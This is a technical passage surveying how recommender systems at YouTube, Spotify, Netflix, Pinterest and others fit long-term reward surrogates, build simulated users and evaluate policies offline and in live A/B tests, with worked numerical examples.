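Wang, Sharma and colleagues argued that a behaviour that predicts more visits in many different groups of users is more likely to cause those visits. This helps to rule out patterns specific to one group, but free time could raise both variety and visits in every group. How variety is measured also matters, because people who came to visit more often consumed more topics but also concentrated more on their favourites. The share of their topics that they returned to repeatedly rose from 15% to 47%, and two other measures of diversity fell. The entropy reward encourages consuming more topics without concentrating on favourites.

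The live tests are better evidence than the logs because their control was the same recommender without the surrogate. The variety reward significantly improved measures of enjoyment and visiting frequency, and the gains grew during the experiment. The homepage reward also made people visit more often, mainly those who had rarely visited before.

### Predicting survey answers

People can visit a platform often without being glad they did. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses surveys in which users rate, from one to five, an item they recently consumed. It includes these ratings in the reward. This is a form of reward shaping, which means changing a learner's reward to guide it towards the intended behaviour.

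Christakopoulou and colleagues compared more than two million ratings with the share of each item that the person had finished. People tended to give higher ratings to items they had finished more of, but those who finished the same share gave quite different ratings. Ratings therefore contain information that viewing time lacks. However, only about 2% of people answer the survey, and one interaction in several thousand has a rating.

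To fill the gaps, the team gave the REINFORCE network a second output that predicts the rating from the user's state and the item. The reward combines the predicted rating with observed engagement. The ratings train only the new output's parameters, not the user state or the item descriptions, which the network learns from the far larger engagement log.

The predicted rating fills in missing survey answers but doesn't solve the problem of delay, since the survey asks about one recent item. Any longer horizon comes from REINFORCE, which adds up the discounted rewards of later items. The prediction also doesn't use what the user did with the item, so an unexpectedly bad viewing can affect only the engagement part of the reward. If the 2% who answer have different standards from everyone else, the predictions for all users will reflect those standards.

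Live tests compared the new candidate generator with one of the same kind that learned only from engagement. The new generator led to significantly more satisfying experiences and fewer unsatisfying ones. Likes increased and dislikes decreased, although neither was part of the reward.

### Podcasts at Spotify

Early signals can also speed up the search for good new items. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) studied a recommender that must learn which items people value in the long run. The full reward takes weeks to arrive, so waiting for it slows learning, but a quick proxy reflects the long-term goal only imperfectly.

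Their method keeps a probability distribution over each item's long-term reward and updates it as data arrive. As an invented example, suppose new listeners to a typical podcast return to it on 6 days, with a standard deviation of 2 between shows. Early data on a new show point to 9 days, and such early estimates have usually been off by about 1. The update weights each figure by one over its variance:

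(6/4 + 9/1) / (1/4 + 1/1) = 8.4 days.

Weeks later, the complete data give a value of 7.5 days, with an error of 0.5. When they replace the early data, the estimate falls to 7.4 days. In the meantime, the system could recommend the podcast more often than weaker ones, while still trying shows it knew little about.

The early signals can be imperfect in this approach, because later rewards correct the estimate if the signals are misleading for a particular show. *Impatient Bandits* (2025), an extended version of the work, contrasts this approach with a bandit for customer retention that optimises a fitted function of short-term outcomes instead of retention itself. A system of that kind never gets this correction unless its designers refit the function.

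*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a podcast recommender that Spotify built to optimise listening over months. It reports that in an A/B test, the recommender performed better over the long term than a control that maximised the share of displayed podcasts that users started to stream. The paper interprets the change to this objective as one step of policy improvement to part of the existing recommender.

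### Reward engineering at Netflix

Netflix relies more on people to match the reward to the outcome. Netflix (2024) treats recommendation as a contextual bandit problem and warns that optimising too heavily for click rate can promote clickbait. Its engineers combine many kinds of member behaviour into a proxy reward and keep revising the formula, a process they call reward engineering. For each revision, they form a hypothesis about what satisfied members do, define a new reward, train a new bandit on it and run an A/B test.

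Some of the feedback used to calculate the reward may arrive late or never. A member might try a series for a few minutes today and take weeks to finish it, or finish it without ever rating it. Netflix therefore predicts the missing feedback from what it has observed so far and calculates the reward from both.

The long-term outcome influences reward design mainly through A/B tests, which the company uses to decide whether to keep a new reward. Each test runs the whole system on real members, so it can reveal when a surrogate only looked good in the logs. But the test evaluates the reward formula as a whole, so designers have to guess which part to change next.

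### Revisits to saved pins

Pinterest users save images and links, called pins, to look at later. *Save, Revisit, Retain* uses whether they return to those saved pins as its long-term signal. The system ranks related pins, the recommendations that appear below a pin when someone opens it.

Its designers first studied when people return to saved pins. About 15% of users saw a saved pin again on the day they saved it, 20% did so the next day and 9% on the ninth day. Fewer users opened a saved pin again, with the share peaking at 7.7% the next day and falling to 1.6% by the ninth. But those who did had more active days over the following month than people who only scrolled past their saved pins. Early revisits were also associated with more activity, though the paper notes that active people may simply come back sooner.

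The designers chose a label that captures most revisits and leaves out much of the accidental scrolling. A saved pin counts as revisited if the user

- sees it again in their own collection on the same day, or
- opens it there on the same day or within the next six days.

The ranker already predicted clicks, long clicks and saves. It gained one more output, the probability that the user will save a pin and revisit it. The final score adds this probability, weighted 1.27 times as heavily as a save. The ranker also received new inputs that count how often other people had revisited each pin.

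The A/B test ran from April 29 to June 26, 2025, with about 12 million users in each group.

| Change from the control | Actions per user | Users who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Saves | +0.94% | +0.64% |
| Saved pins seen again on the same day | +0.65% | +0.93% |
| Saved pins opened again on the same day | +0.95% | +1.17% |
| Saved pins opened again within seven days | +1.18% | +1.42% |
| Total time spent | +0.39% | No significant change |
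| Active users | +0.10% | +0.08% |

Most of the extra revisits seem to have come from extra saves. Saves rose by 0.94% and openings within a week by 1.18%, so openings per save rose by only about 0.24%. Same-day openings per save hardly changed. The increase in active users is good evidence that the new ranker made people use Pinterest more, but the reason could be the extra saves or the new inputs rather than revisits.

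The reward also shifted which topics people saved. Saves rose most for beauty, architecture and entertainment, where the model predicted the most saves followed by a revisit, and fell for finance, health and quotes. People often save health pins but seldom revisit them, perhaps because reading them once is enough. A label based on revisits therefore ranks such a pin below a picture that someone enjoys looking at again. Frequent savers supply most of the labels, so the system learns less about occasional users, whose retention is most in doubt.

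### Rewards from later activity at Pinterest

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues published a broader approach from Pinterest that screens hundreds of possible surrogates and then tests the best ones live. The screening covered people active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. The target was at least three active days in each of the next two weeks, which about 4% of them reached. A random forest used one day's behaviour to predict who would reach the target, and it ranked a person who did above one who didn't 65% to 70% of the time.

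Which behaviours predicted more use depended on how the team measured them. Clicking on many pins and engaging lightly with many topics both seemed to predict more use when the team compared a person's activity with that person's own past, but less use when it compared their actions per pin seen with their usual rate. People who see more pins do more of everything, so the raw counts had mostly captured broad, shallow browsing. Saves, long trails from one pin to the next and deep engagement across several topics predicted more use under both measures. This complicates Google's choice of entropy, which counts a topic towards variety whether the user was absorbed or barely interested. Google's formula reflects the user's level of interest only through the original reward that it multiplies.

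Wang and colleagues turned the screening results into three rewards. The first, for deeper sessions, is the discounted sum of later saves and similar actions described earlier. The second is negative and penalises "shallow closeups", pins that a user opens and abandons almost at once without any valuable action afterwards. The third rewards engagement with pins that lie far from all the user's established interests, and the ranker learns it by giving such examples double weight in training. The first two can enter the ranking score as extra predictions, and an automated search sets their weights so that long-term measures improve while immediate engagement stays level.

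Each test on Pinterest's home feed used 1.5% of traffic and ran for three to four weeks. The team reported results separately for core users and for non-core users, who are less regular. A successful session contains at least one action such as saving a pin, opening a pin or searching.

| Reward | Successful sessions, core users | Successful sessions, non-core | Time spent, core | Time spent, non-core |
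|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for shallow closeups | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

In one test, rewarding deeper sessions also raised weekly active users by about 0.1%.

The figures for the penalty come from its second version. In the first, an opened pin counted as shallow if the user left within one second. Overall results on the home feed improved, but over a longer period retention and engagement fell among non-core users. In the logs, the chance of a later action rises sharply once core users have looked at a pin for about a second, but for non-core users this happens at about half a second. The first version therefore penalised some pins that interested non-core users, which partly explains the decline. The second version used a limit of half a second for non-core users,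 and the number of daily and weekly active users then trended upward in both groups.

Pinterest extended the rewards to other parts of the service. Weekly active users rose by about 0.11% when the company added the reward for deeper sessions to notifications. With the same reward, the share of searches that led to a meaningful action rose by 0.25%. The penalty needed a two-second limit on related pins, because people look at pins there for longer. Each part of the service and each group of users may therefore need its own fitted surrogate, which can become outdated as the product changes.

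### Learning the reward from comparisons

All of these designs need someone to choose a measurable outcome, such as frequent visits or a survey rating. *PrefRec* (Xue, Cai and colleagues, 2023) instead learns a reward from preferences between whole stretches of user behaviour. For example, a judge might prefer a history in which the person comes back steadily to one with a single long binge.

The standard way to learn from such comparisons gives each step of a history a score r and assumes that the probability of preferring history A to history B is

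exp(Σ r over A) / (exp(Σ r over A) + exp(Σ r over B)).

If the scores add up to 3 for A and 2 for B, the model gives a 73% chance that the judge prefers A. If the judge picks B, training raises the scores of the steps in B and lowers those in A. After many comparisons, each step has a reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning method can maximise the sum of these rewards. The judges don't have to write a formula, but f now predicts their opinion of a history, so it serves users' interests only as far as the judges can recognise those interests in a log of clicks and visits.

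### Long-term labels and planning

A long-term label does not by itself make a system plan over several steps.

| System | What f predicts, or what the designers used to choose it | Learner | How later steps count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Sharma and colleagues | Becoming a frequent visitor | REINFORCE | Discounted sum of later rewards |
| Christakopoulou and colleagues | Survey rating of an item | REINFORCE | Discounted sum of later rewards |
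| McDonald and colleagues | Long-term reward of an item | Bandit | Only through the predicted reward |
| *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* | Long-term listening | One step of policy improvement | Through the predicted value |
| Netflix | Feedback still to come | Contextual bandit | Only through the proxy reward |
| *Save, Revisit, Retain* | A revisit within a week | Supervised ranker | Only through the label |
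| Wang and colleagues | Sustained activity over two weeks | Supervised ranker | Later actions in the session, through the label |
| *PrefRec* | Judges' preferences between histories | Reinforcement learning | Sum of learned rewards |

The REINFORCE systems and the Pinterest rankers differ less in practice than their names suggest. When a Pinterest ranker learns to predict the discounted sum of later saves, it estimates an item's value on the assumption that the existing recommender makes every later choice. Ranking by that estimate is one step of policy improvement, as with Sarsa on YouTube's homepage. Google's REINFORCE recommenders make much the same assumption, because they correct only for the current choice.

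## Simulated users for training and testing

A fitted reward shortens the wait for feedback, but designers still can't see how people respond to a new policy until it makes recommendations. A bad policy can lose sales and drive users away in the meantime. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual-Taobao*, point out that live trials also take days to months. A user simulator lets a policy make its early mistakes without affecting real users.

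Logs are cheaper than live trials, but they contain responses only to what earlier systems showed. Mladenov and Hsu (2019), in the Google post *RecSim*, add that logs omit many of the factors behind a user's choice. Logs are therefore a poor basis for predicting the long-term results of a policy that differs much from the one that produced them. A simulator can produce a response to any recommendation, but that response is a guess based on the simulator's model of people.

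### The parts of a simulator

A simulator for long-term recommendation needs a state for each user, such as her interests and the time she has left in the session. A choice model determines which item she picks, if any, and a response model determines what she does with it. A transition model then changes her state, and an exit rule ends the session. The table shows these parts in the simulation that tested SlateQ and in Virtual-Taobao, a simulator of product search on the Chinese shopping site Taobao.

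| Part | SlateQ simulation | Virtual-Taobao |
|---|---|---|
| User state | Interest in each of 20 topics, time left | Customer's features and search request |
| Choice | One of three documents, or none | Buy, turn the page or leave |
| Response | Consumes the document and discovers its quality | A purchase earns a reward of 1 |
| State change | Interest in the topic shifts, time runs down | Only the page number changes |
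| Exit | No time left | Customer buys, leaves or reaches the last page |

Planning ahead can beat a myopic policy only if recommendations change the user's state or when she leaves (the last two rows). RecoGym, a simulator that mixes ordinary browsing with recommendations, gives only bandit-style feedback. It does not let researchers configure how a user's state changes, as Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues (2021) note in *RecSim NG*.

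### Users written by hand

Google's RecSim (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) is a toolkit for building simulated users from explicit rules. It lets researchers vary their assumptions about users' preferences, hidden states and choices. The SlateQ simulation is an example of what they can build.

Each user in that simulation has an interest between −1 and 1 in every topic, and each document belongs to one topic. Six topics have an average quality between 0 and 3, and the other 14 between −3 and 0. Consuming a document takes

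4 − 1.06 × quality

units from the user's budget of 200, so a good document partly refills the time it used. A slate that the user passes over costs 0.5 units.

Consuming a document also moves the user's interest I in its topic by 0.3 × |I| × (1 − |I|). An interest of 0.5 moves by 0.075, with a 75% chance of becoming stronger, while an interest of 0.9 moves by 0.027, with a 95% chance.

The recommender in these tests could see the users' interests and the documents' quality. RecSim also lets designers hide such features, so that the recommender has to infer them from users' behaviour. Mladenov and Hsu want researchers to be able to isolate one aspect of behaviour and ignore the rest. They say that reproducing all of users' behaviour accurately is not an explicit goal.

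RecSim NG, the 2021 successor to RecSim, still lets designers write the model's structure by hand, but it can estimate unknown parameters from data. A designer might specify that a hidden satisfaction level affects how often people return, and have the software estimate the size of that effect from logs. The platform can also simulate the creators who supply the content, since a recommender's choices affect them too. Because its parts are separate, researchers can test a screen and a voice interface on the same simulated population by changing only the response model. Mladenov and colleagues mainly present it as a way to compare methods under controlled conditions, though they think it may also help generate training data for live systems.

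### Users fitted to logs

Shi and colleagues built their simulated customers from hundreds of millions of customer records. They first created customers with search requests using a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake examples and another learns to tell them from real ones. On its own, this method produced mainly the most common kinds of customer, so they added a term that rewards variety and another that penalises differences from the real mix of customer types.

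A second model learned to imitate customers by producing sequences of purchases, page turns and exits, and it earned a reward when a discriminator could not distinguish these from real ones. The recorded customers had been reacting to Taobao's existing search engine, so a model that only copied their behaviour might fail once the engine changed. Shi and colleagues therefore trained a model of the engine together with the customer model, so that the simulated customers would respond sensibly to different engines.

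A search policy trained in the simulator increased revenue on the real site by more than 2% compared with a supervised method. This shows that learned simulators can be useful, but this one modeled only a short horizon. A simulated customer who turns the page keeps the same features and request, and once she buys or leaves, the simulator draws a new customer. In the simulation, the search results can affect whether she looks at another page, but not what she wants next or whether she comes back next week.

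The simulator was also most accurate for policies close to the one that had produced its data. A powerful learning algorithm could easily find a policy that did well with the simulated customers and badly with real ones. Shi and colleagues did not have the old policy, so they could not measure how far a new one had moved from it. They limited the size of the new policy's actions instead. Keeping the new policy close to the old one also limits how much it can improve.

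Small simulator errors matter more over a long horizon. Suppose a simulator puts the chance that a user continues after each video at 90% when the true chance is 88%. The error is small for one video, but the average simulated session lasts 10 videos and the average real one 8.3. A policy trained in the simulator to maximise session length will favour the situations in which the simulator overestimates this chance.

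KuaiSim (2023) is a simulator based on logs from Kuaishou. Xia, Peng and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, describe it as covering single requests, whole sessions and users' returns across sessions. In their experiments, it predicted rewards based on clicks and updated each user's state from that user's history. But they themselves wrote part of the rule for when users leave, as Gao and colleagues did in their simulation of users who quit when a category recurs. A simulator can therefore model clicks realistically but still rely on an invented rule for when users leave.

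### Language models as users

Large language models offer another way to simulate users. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommenders built from AI agents, gives RecAgent as a key example. In RecAgent, language-model agents generate whole sequences of interactions. Each agent in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) has a profile, a memory of recent choices and a full history, which the language model periodically reviews to update the profile. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), an agent reads a page of recommendations as text and sees a longer description of any item it clicks.

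Simulated users based on language models can respond to a new film or book from its description, with no past clicks to learn from. However, *SR-Agent* (2026) cites an evaluation which found that they can deviate systematically from human behaviour. The evaluation covered choosing items, expressing preferences, asking for recommendations and giving feedback.

Another test compares the agents' ratings with real ones. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *More Than a Score*, ran three simulators, including Agent4Rec, with the same language model on Amazon reviews of phone accessories, baby products and books. Their own simulator missed the real rating by 0.58 to 0.83 stars on average, compared with 0.69 to 0.89 for Agent4Rec and 1.30 to 1.52 for the third simulator. The best two simulators wrote reviews that were about equally similar to real ones.

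This is limited evidence that the simulated users behave like people. The prompt for the best simulator includes the user's average rating and the item's average rating, but the comparison has no baseline that uses these averages alone. People also review mostly things they chose to buy, so the test can't show how they would respond to items they would never have picked. It also covers one rating at a time, so it doesn't capture fatigue or users leaving and coming back.

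Some simulators also report how satisfied the user is. *Beyond Action Imitation* (2026) describes one for online advertising that gives an action, a satisfaction score from 1 to 4 and a reason for scrolling on or leaving. Under its instructions, a click or purchase normally implies a score of at least 3, and exceptions such as an accidental tap need an explanation. This keeps the answers consistent but builds in the assumption that people who click are usually satisfied, so the simulator would be of little use for testing whether extra clicks leave people better off.

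### Written feedback during training

Chen and colleagues built their simulator for VerRec, a method for training recommenders that generate items. The recommender suggests an item. A language model playing the user then rates it and writes a short review, and the recommender tries again with the review in its prompt. In one example, the first suggestion for a reader of *The Hobbit* and *Harry Potter* was *Twilight*. The simulated reader rated it 2 out of 5, with a review calling for less romance and more adventure. The recommender then suggested *The Lightning Thief*.

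The first and second suggestions go into one group for a GRPO update. As in the earlier GRPO tests on Amazon reviews, the reward depends on whether a suggestion matches the logged next item and on the model's ranking. The simulated review only changes which items the recommender tries, so a poor review wastes an attempt but does not lead to a reward for a bad item.

When Chen and colleagues gave the recommender reviews written for a different user, it did worse than with no reviews. With reviews written for the correct user, it ranked the logged next item in its top ten 5.25% of the time for phone accessories, compared with 4.77% for a method that started from the same model and used only numerical rewards. The gains on the other two datasets were 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Training took 1.47 times as long.

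VerRec was tested only on logged reviews. Its reward stops at the next purchase, so its horizon is short.

### Spotify's test on real listeners

Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a playlist generator for Spotify on simulated listeners and then tested it on real ones. Choosing 30 tracks in order from a pool of 1,000 gives about 10⁸⁹ possible playlists, so their system adds one track at a time. SlateQ's assumption that a user picks only one item does not fit playlists.

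The team trained its user model on sessions in which Spotify had shuffled the songs at random, which removes the influence of the old system's ordering. The model predicts whether a person will finish a track, skip it, or listen for longer than a set time. One version treats each track separately. The other, a recurrent network, also uses the earlier tracks and the listener's responses to them, and predicts more accurately.

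The recommender is a Q-network that takes the state and one candidate track and estimates the track's long-term value. It can therefore work with any pool of tracks, including new ones. Its reward is the predicted probability that the listener finishes the track. Tomasi and colleagues trained it with the simpler user model because training with the sequential one was much harder.

This choice removes any benefit from planning ahead. In the simpler model, a track has the same chance of being finished whatever came before it, so the best policy is to sort the tracks by that chance, which needs no reinforcement learning. On a public dataset with 15 tracks ordered per session, the sequential model predicted 1.94 completed tracks for the trained agent's order, 2.46 for sorting and 0.98 for a random order.

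The live test lasted a week and covered two million users. It compared Spotify's production system with the agent, simple sorting, a random order, and a ranking by user-track similarity. The table gives the changes from the production system, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Simple sorting | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tracks per session | −2.9% (−39% to +34%) | +10.2% (−27% to +47%) |
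| Share of started tracks completed | +10.0% (−7% to +26%) | +5.4% (−15% to +26%) |
| Skip rate | −5.5% (−19% to +8%) | −7.8% (−24% to +8%) |

Neither policy differed significantly from the production system on these measures. Tomasi and colleagues take this as confirmation that the simulator works, since they expected the agent to match simple sorting and simple sorting to match production. But the intervals are so wide that the agent could have reduced completed tracks by a quarter, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the systems are equally good.

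The ordering of the policies is more informative. The simulator ranked the random order last, the similarity ranking second to last, and the agent and simple sorting roughly level at the top. The live test gave the same order, except for a small gap between the top two that could be due to chance. The simulator could therefore separate clearly bad policies from good ones.

Tomasi and colleagues then extrapolated from these four policies to predict that an agent trained with the sequential model would do better still. They did not test that agent on listeners, although only that agent could have benefited from planning ahead. The live test is evidence that a simulator's predictions of immediate responses carry over to real people, but it does not show whether the simulator's delayed effects would too.

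### Where the delayed effects come from

Planning ahead improves results in a simulator only if the simulator includes a delayed effect, whether from its data or its author. In the SlateQ simulation, that effect comes from the rule for how much time a document uses. The table uses two invented variants to show how changing this rule affects the approximate number of documents in a session, ignoring slates that the user passes over.

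| Effect of quality on time | Average quality −1 | Average quality 0 | Average quality 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good documents refill the budget (original) | 40 | 50 | 68 |
| No effect | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Poor documents refill the budget | 68 | 50 | 40 |

A long-horizon learner would look for good documents in the first version, ignore quality in the second, and look for poor documents in the third. It could beat a myopic recommender in the first and third, so its gain would not show which version describes real people.

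In 2026, Xia and colleagues used a language model to plan which categories to show, to try to improve long-term satisfaction. The model receives the categories and responses in a user's session so far, along with three written summaries of earlier sessions, mostly ones with high total rewards. It then chooses a set of categories, and an ordinary reinforcement learning policy picks six items from them.

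Xia and colleagues tested this in KuaiSim, with sessions of at most 20 lists. They added a rule that a user loses one of her remaining lists whenever two consecutive lists contain items from the same category. If every list repeats a category, the session ends after 11 lists, because each list after the first uses up two. The table shows some results for simulated users based on Kuaishou's KuaiRec dataset. DNaIR is an earlier method that adds variety and novelty to the reward.

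| Method | Lists per session | Reward per list | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAC, a reinforcement learning method with no reward for variety | 11.0 | 0.55 | 6.0 |
| TD3 | 11.0 | 0.80 | 8.8 |
| DNaIR | 13.1 | 0.71 | 9.2 |
| Language-model planner | 16.4 | 0.64 | 10.5 |

The planner had the highest total reward because its sessions were longer, though users responded less well to each of its lists than to those from TD3 or DNaIR. On the other dataset, its reward per list was almost the same as DNaIR's, and its 25% advantage in total reward came entirely from longer sessions. A planner that avoids recently shown categories has an obvious advantage when repeated categories end sessions early. Xia and colleagues did not test it on people, so it is unknown whether real viewers would stay longer or just click less.

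Such results can still show whether an algorithm can find a delayed effect when one exists. Whole-slate Q-learning largely failed to exploit the effect in the SlateQ simulation, and ordinary Q-learning often missed the benefit of Kale over Choc. Developers can learn from these failures without knowing how strong the effects are in real life. Claims about how much users would gain need evidence that the effects exist outside the simulator.

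### Checking a simulator against reality

Developers can check a simulator against a real experiment by fitting it to data from before the experiment, running both tested policies in it, and comparing the predicted difference with the measured one. The 100-day test on Kuaishou would be a demanding case because the simulator would have to predict both the small rise in retention and the sharper gains after day 80. A simulator that reproduces ordinary logs but fails to predict such results may have mistaken the effects of users' free time for effects of the recommendations.

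Developers can also vary the user model, train a policy on one version and test it on the others. Ie and colleagues did this with the cascade model, but they kept the rule that good documents save time. A stronger test would weaken that rule step by step until the long-horizon policy loses its advantage. That point gives a threshold developers can check against live data, like the continuation rate of about 62% for item B in the earlier example.

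Ranking several policies is less demanding, because a simulator can be wrong about the size of every gain and still put the policies in the right order, which is enough to decide which ones deserve a live test. Four policies have 24 possible orders, so a simulator would get the right one by chance about 4% of the time. Spotify's evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because its top two policies were practically tied. Rankings can also depend on the simulator, and TD3's rank differed between the two simulations based on KuaiRand.

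For long-horizon methods, the policies in such a comparison should differ mainly in how far ahead they optimize, and the live tests should last long enough for users to leave or come back. The YouTube homepage test of SlateQ comes closest to this, but it compared only two policies and lasted three weeks.

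## Measuring long-term gains in logs and live experiments

A simulator's forecast is only as accurate as its model of how people behave. Developers can also estimate a new policy's value from an old policy's log, a method called off-policy evaluation. It uses the same importance weights that YouTube used for training, but the result is an estimate, such as the reward per session that the new policy would have earned.

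### Estimates from an old policy's log

Suppose an old policy showed item A to 90% of users and item B to 10%, and a new policy would show each to half. A brings a reward of 1 and B a reward of 2, so the new policy is worth 1.5 per recommendation. (The numbers are invented.)

Importance sampling multiplies each logged reward by its weight, which is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B. The average is 0.9 × 0.56 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1.5, which is correct. But two-thirds of it comes from the 10% of records that show B, so in a small log the estimate depends heavily on a few users.

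The direct method trains a model to predict each item's reward, then averages the predictions for the items that the new policy would show. For a policy that shows A and B equally often, the estimate is 1.25 if the model predicts 1 for A but only 1.5 for B, which appears less often in the training data.

The doubly robust method starts from the model's estimate and adds a weighted average of the model's errors in the log:

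estimate = model's estimate + average of w × (r − predicted r).

The model's prediction is correct for A and 0.5 too low for B, so the correction is 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the estimate is 1.5. This estimate is correct on average if either the weights or the model is correct. It is usually less noisy than importance sampling because the weights multiply only the model's errors.

The weight of a whole session is the product of the weights at each step, as in training. Over 20 recommendations, a weight of 1.2 at every step gives a session weight of about 38, while a weight of 0.8 gives about 0.01, so the first session counts more than 3,000 times as much as the second.

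If the weight at each step is 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, then with 20 recommendations per session, the estimate is about as precise as a plain average over 46% of the sessions. With 100 recommendations per session, that share falls to 2%. Real policies often differ by much more than 20% at a single step.

According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, evaluation for recommenders typically treats each recommendation as a separate contextual bandit problem. This keeps the importance weights manageable, but it leaves out the delayed effects that a long-horizon policy is supposed to exploit.

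*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement learning platform at Facebook. After each round of training, the platform runs three estimators that treat steps separately and three that handle sequences. The researchers acknowledge that the first three are biased for longer sequences, but keep them because they are simple. On one Facebook dataset, the estimators predicted that a new policy would earn 1.5 to 1.8 times the cumulative reward of the old system. The researchers report no live result to check this prediction against.

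### Weighting by early signals

The fitted stand-ins for long-term satisfaction avoid large weights, but they need the early signals to carry the whole effect of a recommendation. Saito and colleagues, in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, relax this condition by splitting the expected long-term reward into two parts:

q(x, a, s) = g(x, s) + h(x, a, s).

Here x describes the user, a is the recommendation and s is the set of early signals. The first part, g, is what the signals predict. The second, h, is any further effect of the recommended item among users with the same signals. The stricter condition amounts to assuming that h is zero.

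Their estimator averages this quantity over the log:

w(x, s) × (r − ĥ(x, a, s)) + ĥ(x, π).

In this formula, r is the observed long-term reward, ĥ is a fitted model and ĥ(x, π) is its average prediction under the new policy. The formula resembles the doubly robust method, but the weight w compares how often the two policies produce the early signals s, instead of how often they choose item a.

Suppose an old policy shows playlist A 90% of the time and playlist B 10%, and a new policy reverses the shares. The usual importance weights are 0.11 for A and 9 for B, so 1,000 records are about as informative as 120 unweighted ones. Now suppose half of the listeners play music in the first week whichever playlist they see. Both policies then produce the same early signals, so weights based on those signals are all 1 and all 1,000 records count fully. If B also keeps people listening in the third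 week in a way that the first week doesn't reveal, only ĥ can capture that effect.

The estimate is correct on average if items affect long-term value only through the early signals, or if ĥ correctly estimates the differences between items for users with the same signals. The variance of its weights is never higher than that of the usual importance weights.

Saito and colleagues tested the method on data from a music streaming platform. About four million randomly chosen users received one of three recommendation policies for three weeks in May 2023. Each method predicted third-week streams from older logs and first-week signals such as clicks, likes and streams. The table shows the mean squared error for each policy, multiplied by 1,000.

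| Method | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early signals only | 8.3 | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| Importance sampling | 8.5 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| Doubly robust | 8.1 | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| New method | 7.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |

The doubly robust method's errors were 9% to 15% larger than the new method's. The new method's advantage is modest, and the comparison doesn't show how often each method would have picked the best policy. In simulations where the new policy was about 4% better than the old one, the new method identified the better policy 65% of the time, compared with 55% for importance sampling and the doubly robust method, which is barely better than guessing. Platforms have much more data than these simulations, but many of the live gains they look for are well below 1%.

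The method treats the problem as a single decision with a delayed outcome, so it avoids multiplying weights. But a listener's streams in the third week also depend on many recommendations in between, which the formula doesn't represent separately.

### Predicting the next item

Researchers without a live platform often use a simpler test, in which they hide the next item a user chose and check whether the system ranks it near the top. *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* (Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, 2023) reviewed papers from major conferences between 2017 and October 2022. Of 39 that used reinforcement learning to recommend items in sequence, 24 evaluated offline, and 22 of those used next-item prediction.

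This test is myopic because the log stays the same whatever the system recommends. If the log for the earlier feed with items A and B comes from a system that nearly always showed A, a recommender that always ranks A first will score almost perfectly, although a feed of B is worth more than twice as much at γ = 0.9. Even with a delayed reward, such as whether a purchase proved satisfactory, the test can't show whether a varied sequence would have kept the user from getting bored.

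The test also favours policies that imitate the old system, and it can hide serious failures. If a critic ranks the logged item third and an item it greatly overvalues first, the result counts as a top-ten success, but real users would see the overvalued item first. Deffayet and colleagues warn that such errors can grow without limit when a system combines bootstrapping, neural networks and off-policy data, as many of these recommenders do.

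Off-policy evaluation also has problems. If developers train and evaluate a policy with the same estimated probabilities, both steps share the same errors. In the extreme case, the policy looks optimal whatever its true quality.

Reinforcement learning has often improved next-item prediction, even though it optimizes long-term reward. Labarca, Parra and Toro Icarte (2024) investigated why in *On the Unexpected Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Recommendation*. They proved that for any discount factor γ above 0, the policy with the highest long-term reward can do arbitrarily worse at next-item prediction than a model trained for it. On a given log, this policy can never beat the best possible next-item predictor.

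Labarca and colleagues then examined a popular design in which one network has two outputs. The first predicts the next item and makes the recommendations. The second learns Q-values, with a reward of 1 for a click, 5 for a purchase and γ = 0.5. Q-learning can therefore improve the recommendations only by improving the summary of the user's history that both outputs share. They replaced Q-learning with other tasks and measured how often the next purchase was in the top five recommendations on RetailRocket, a shopping dataset.

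| Second training task | Purchases in the top five |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| Q-learning | 19.2% |
| Estimating the value of the logged choices, without looking for better ones | 19.6% |
| Predicting whether the next two interactions are clicks or purchases | 16.4% |
| Predicting the number of past interactions | 19.8% |

Counting past interactions helped as much as Q-learning did, although it involves no reward or planning. This suggests that Q-learning's gain came from a better summary of the user's history. A better next-item score is not evidence of long-term gains, but the finding concerns only one way of using reinforcement learning and doesn't rule out such gains elsewhere.

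### Facebook's notifications

Live tests avoid these problems because real people respond to the new policy. One of the first large deployments described in the literature controlled whether Facebook sent or dropped notifications.

Facebook's earlier system predicted clicks and other responses, added them up with weights, and used the score to filter notifications. This ignored what the person would have done without the notification. Gauci and colleagues trained a Q-network with rewards for interactions and activity on Facebook and a penalty for each notification sent. The new system compares the values of its two actions and sends a notification if

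sigmoid(Q(send) − Q(drop)) ≥ threshold,

where the sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

In a made-up example, a devoted user has a Q-value of 10 with the notification and 9.9 without it, because she would open the app anyway, while an occasional user has 3 and 2. The sigmoid of the difference is 0.52 for the devoted user and 0.73 for the occasional one, so with a threshold of 0.6 only the occasional user gets a notification. An automatic controller adjusts the threshold to keep the share of notifications sent close to the old system's, so the new policy can't outperform it just by sending more.

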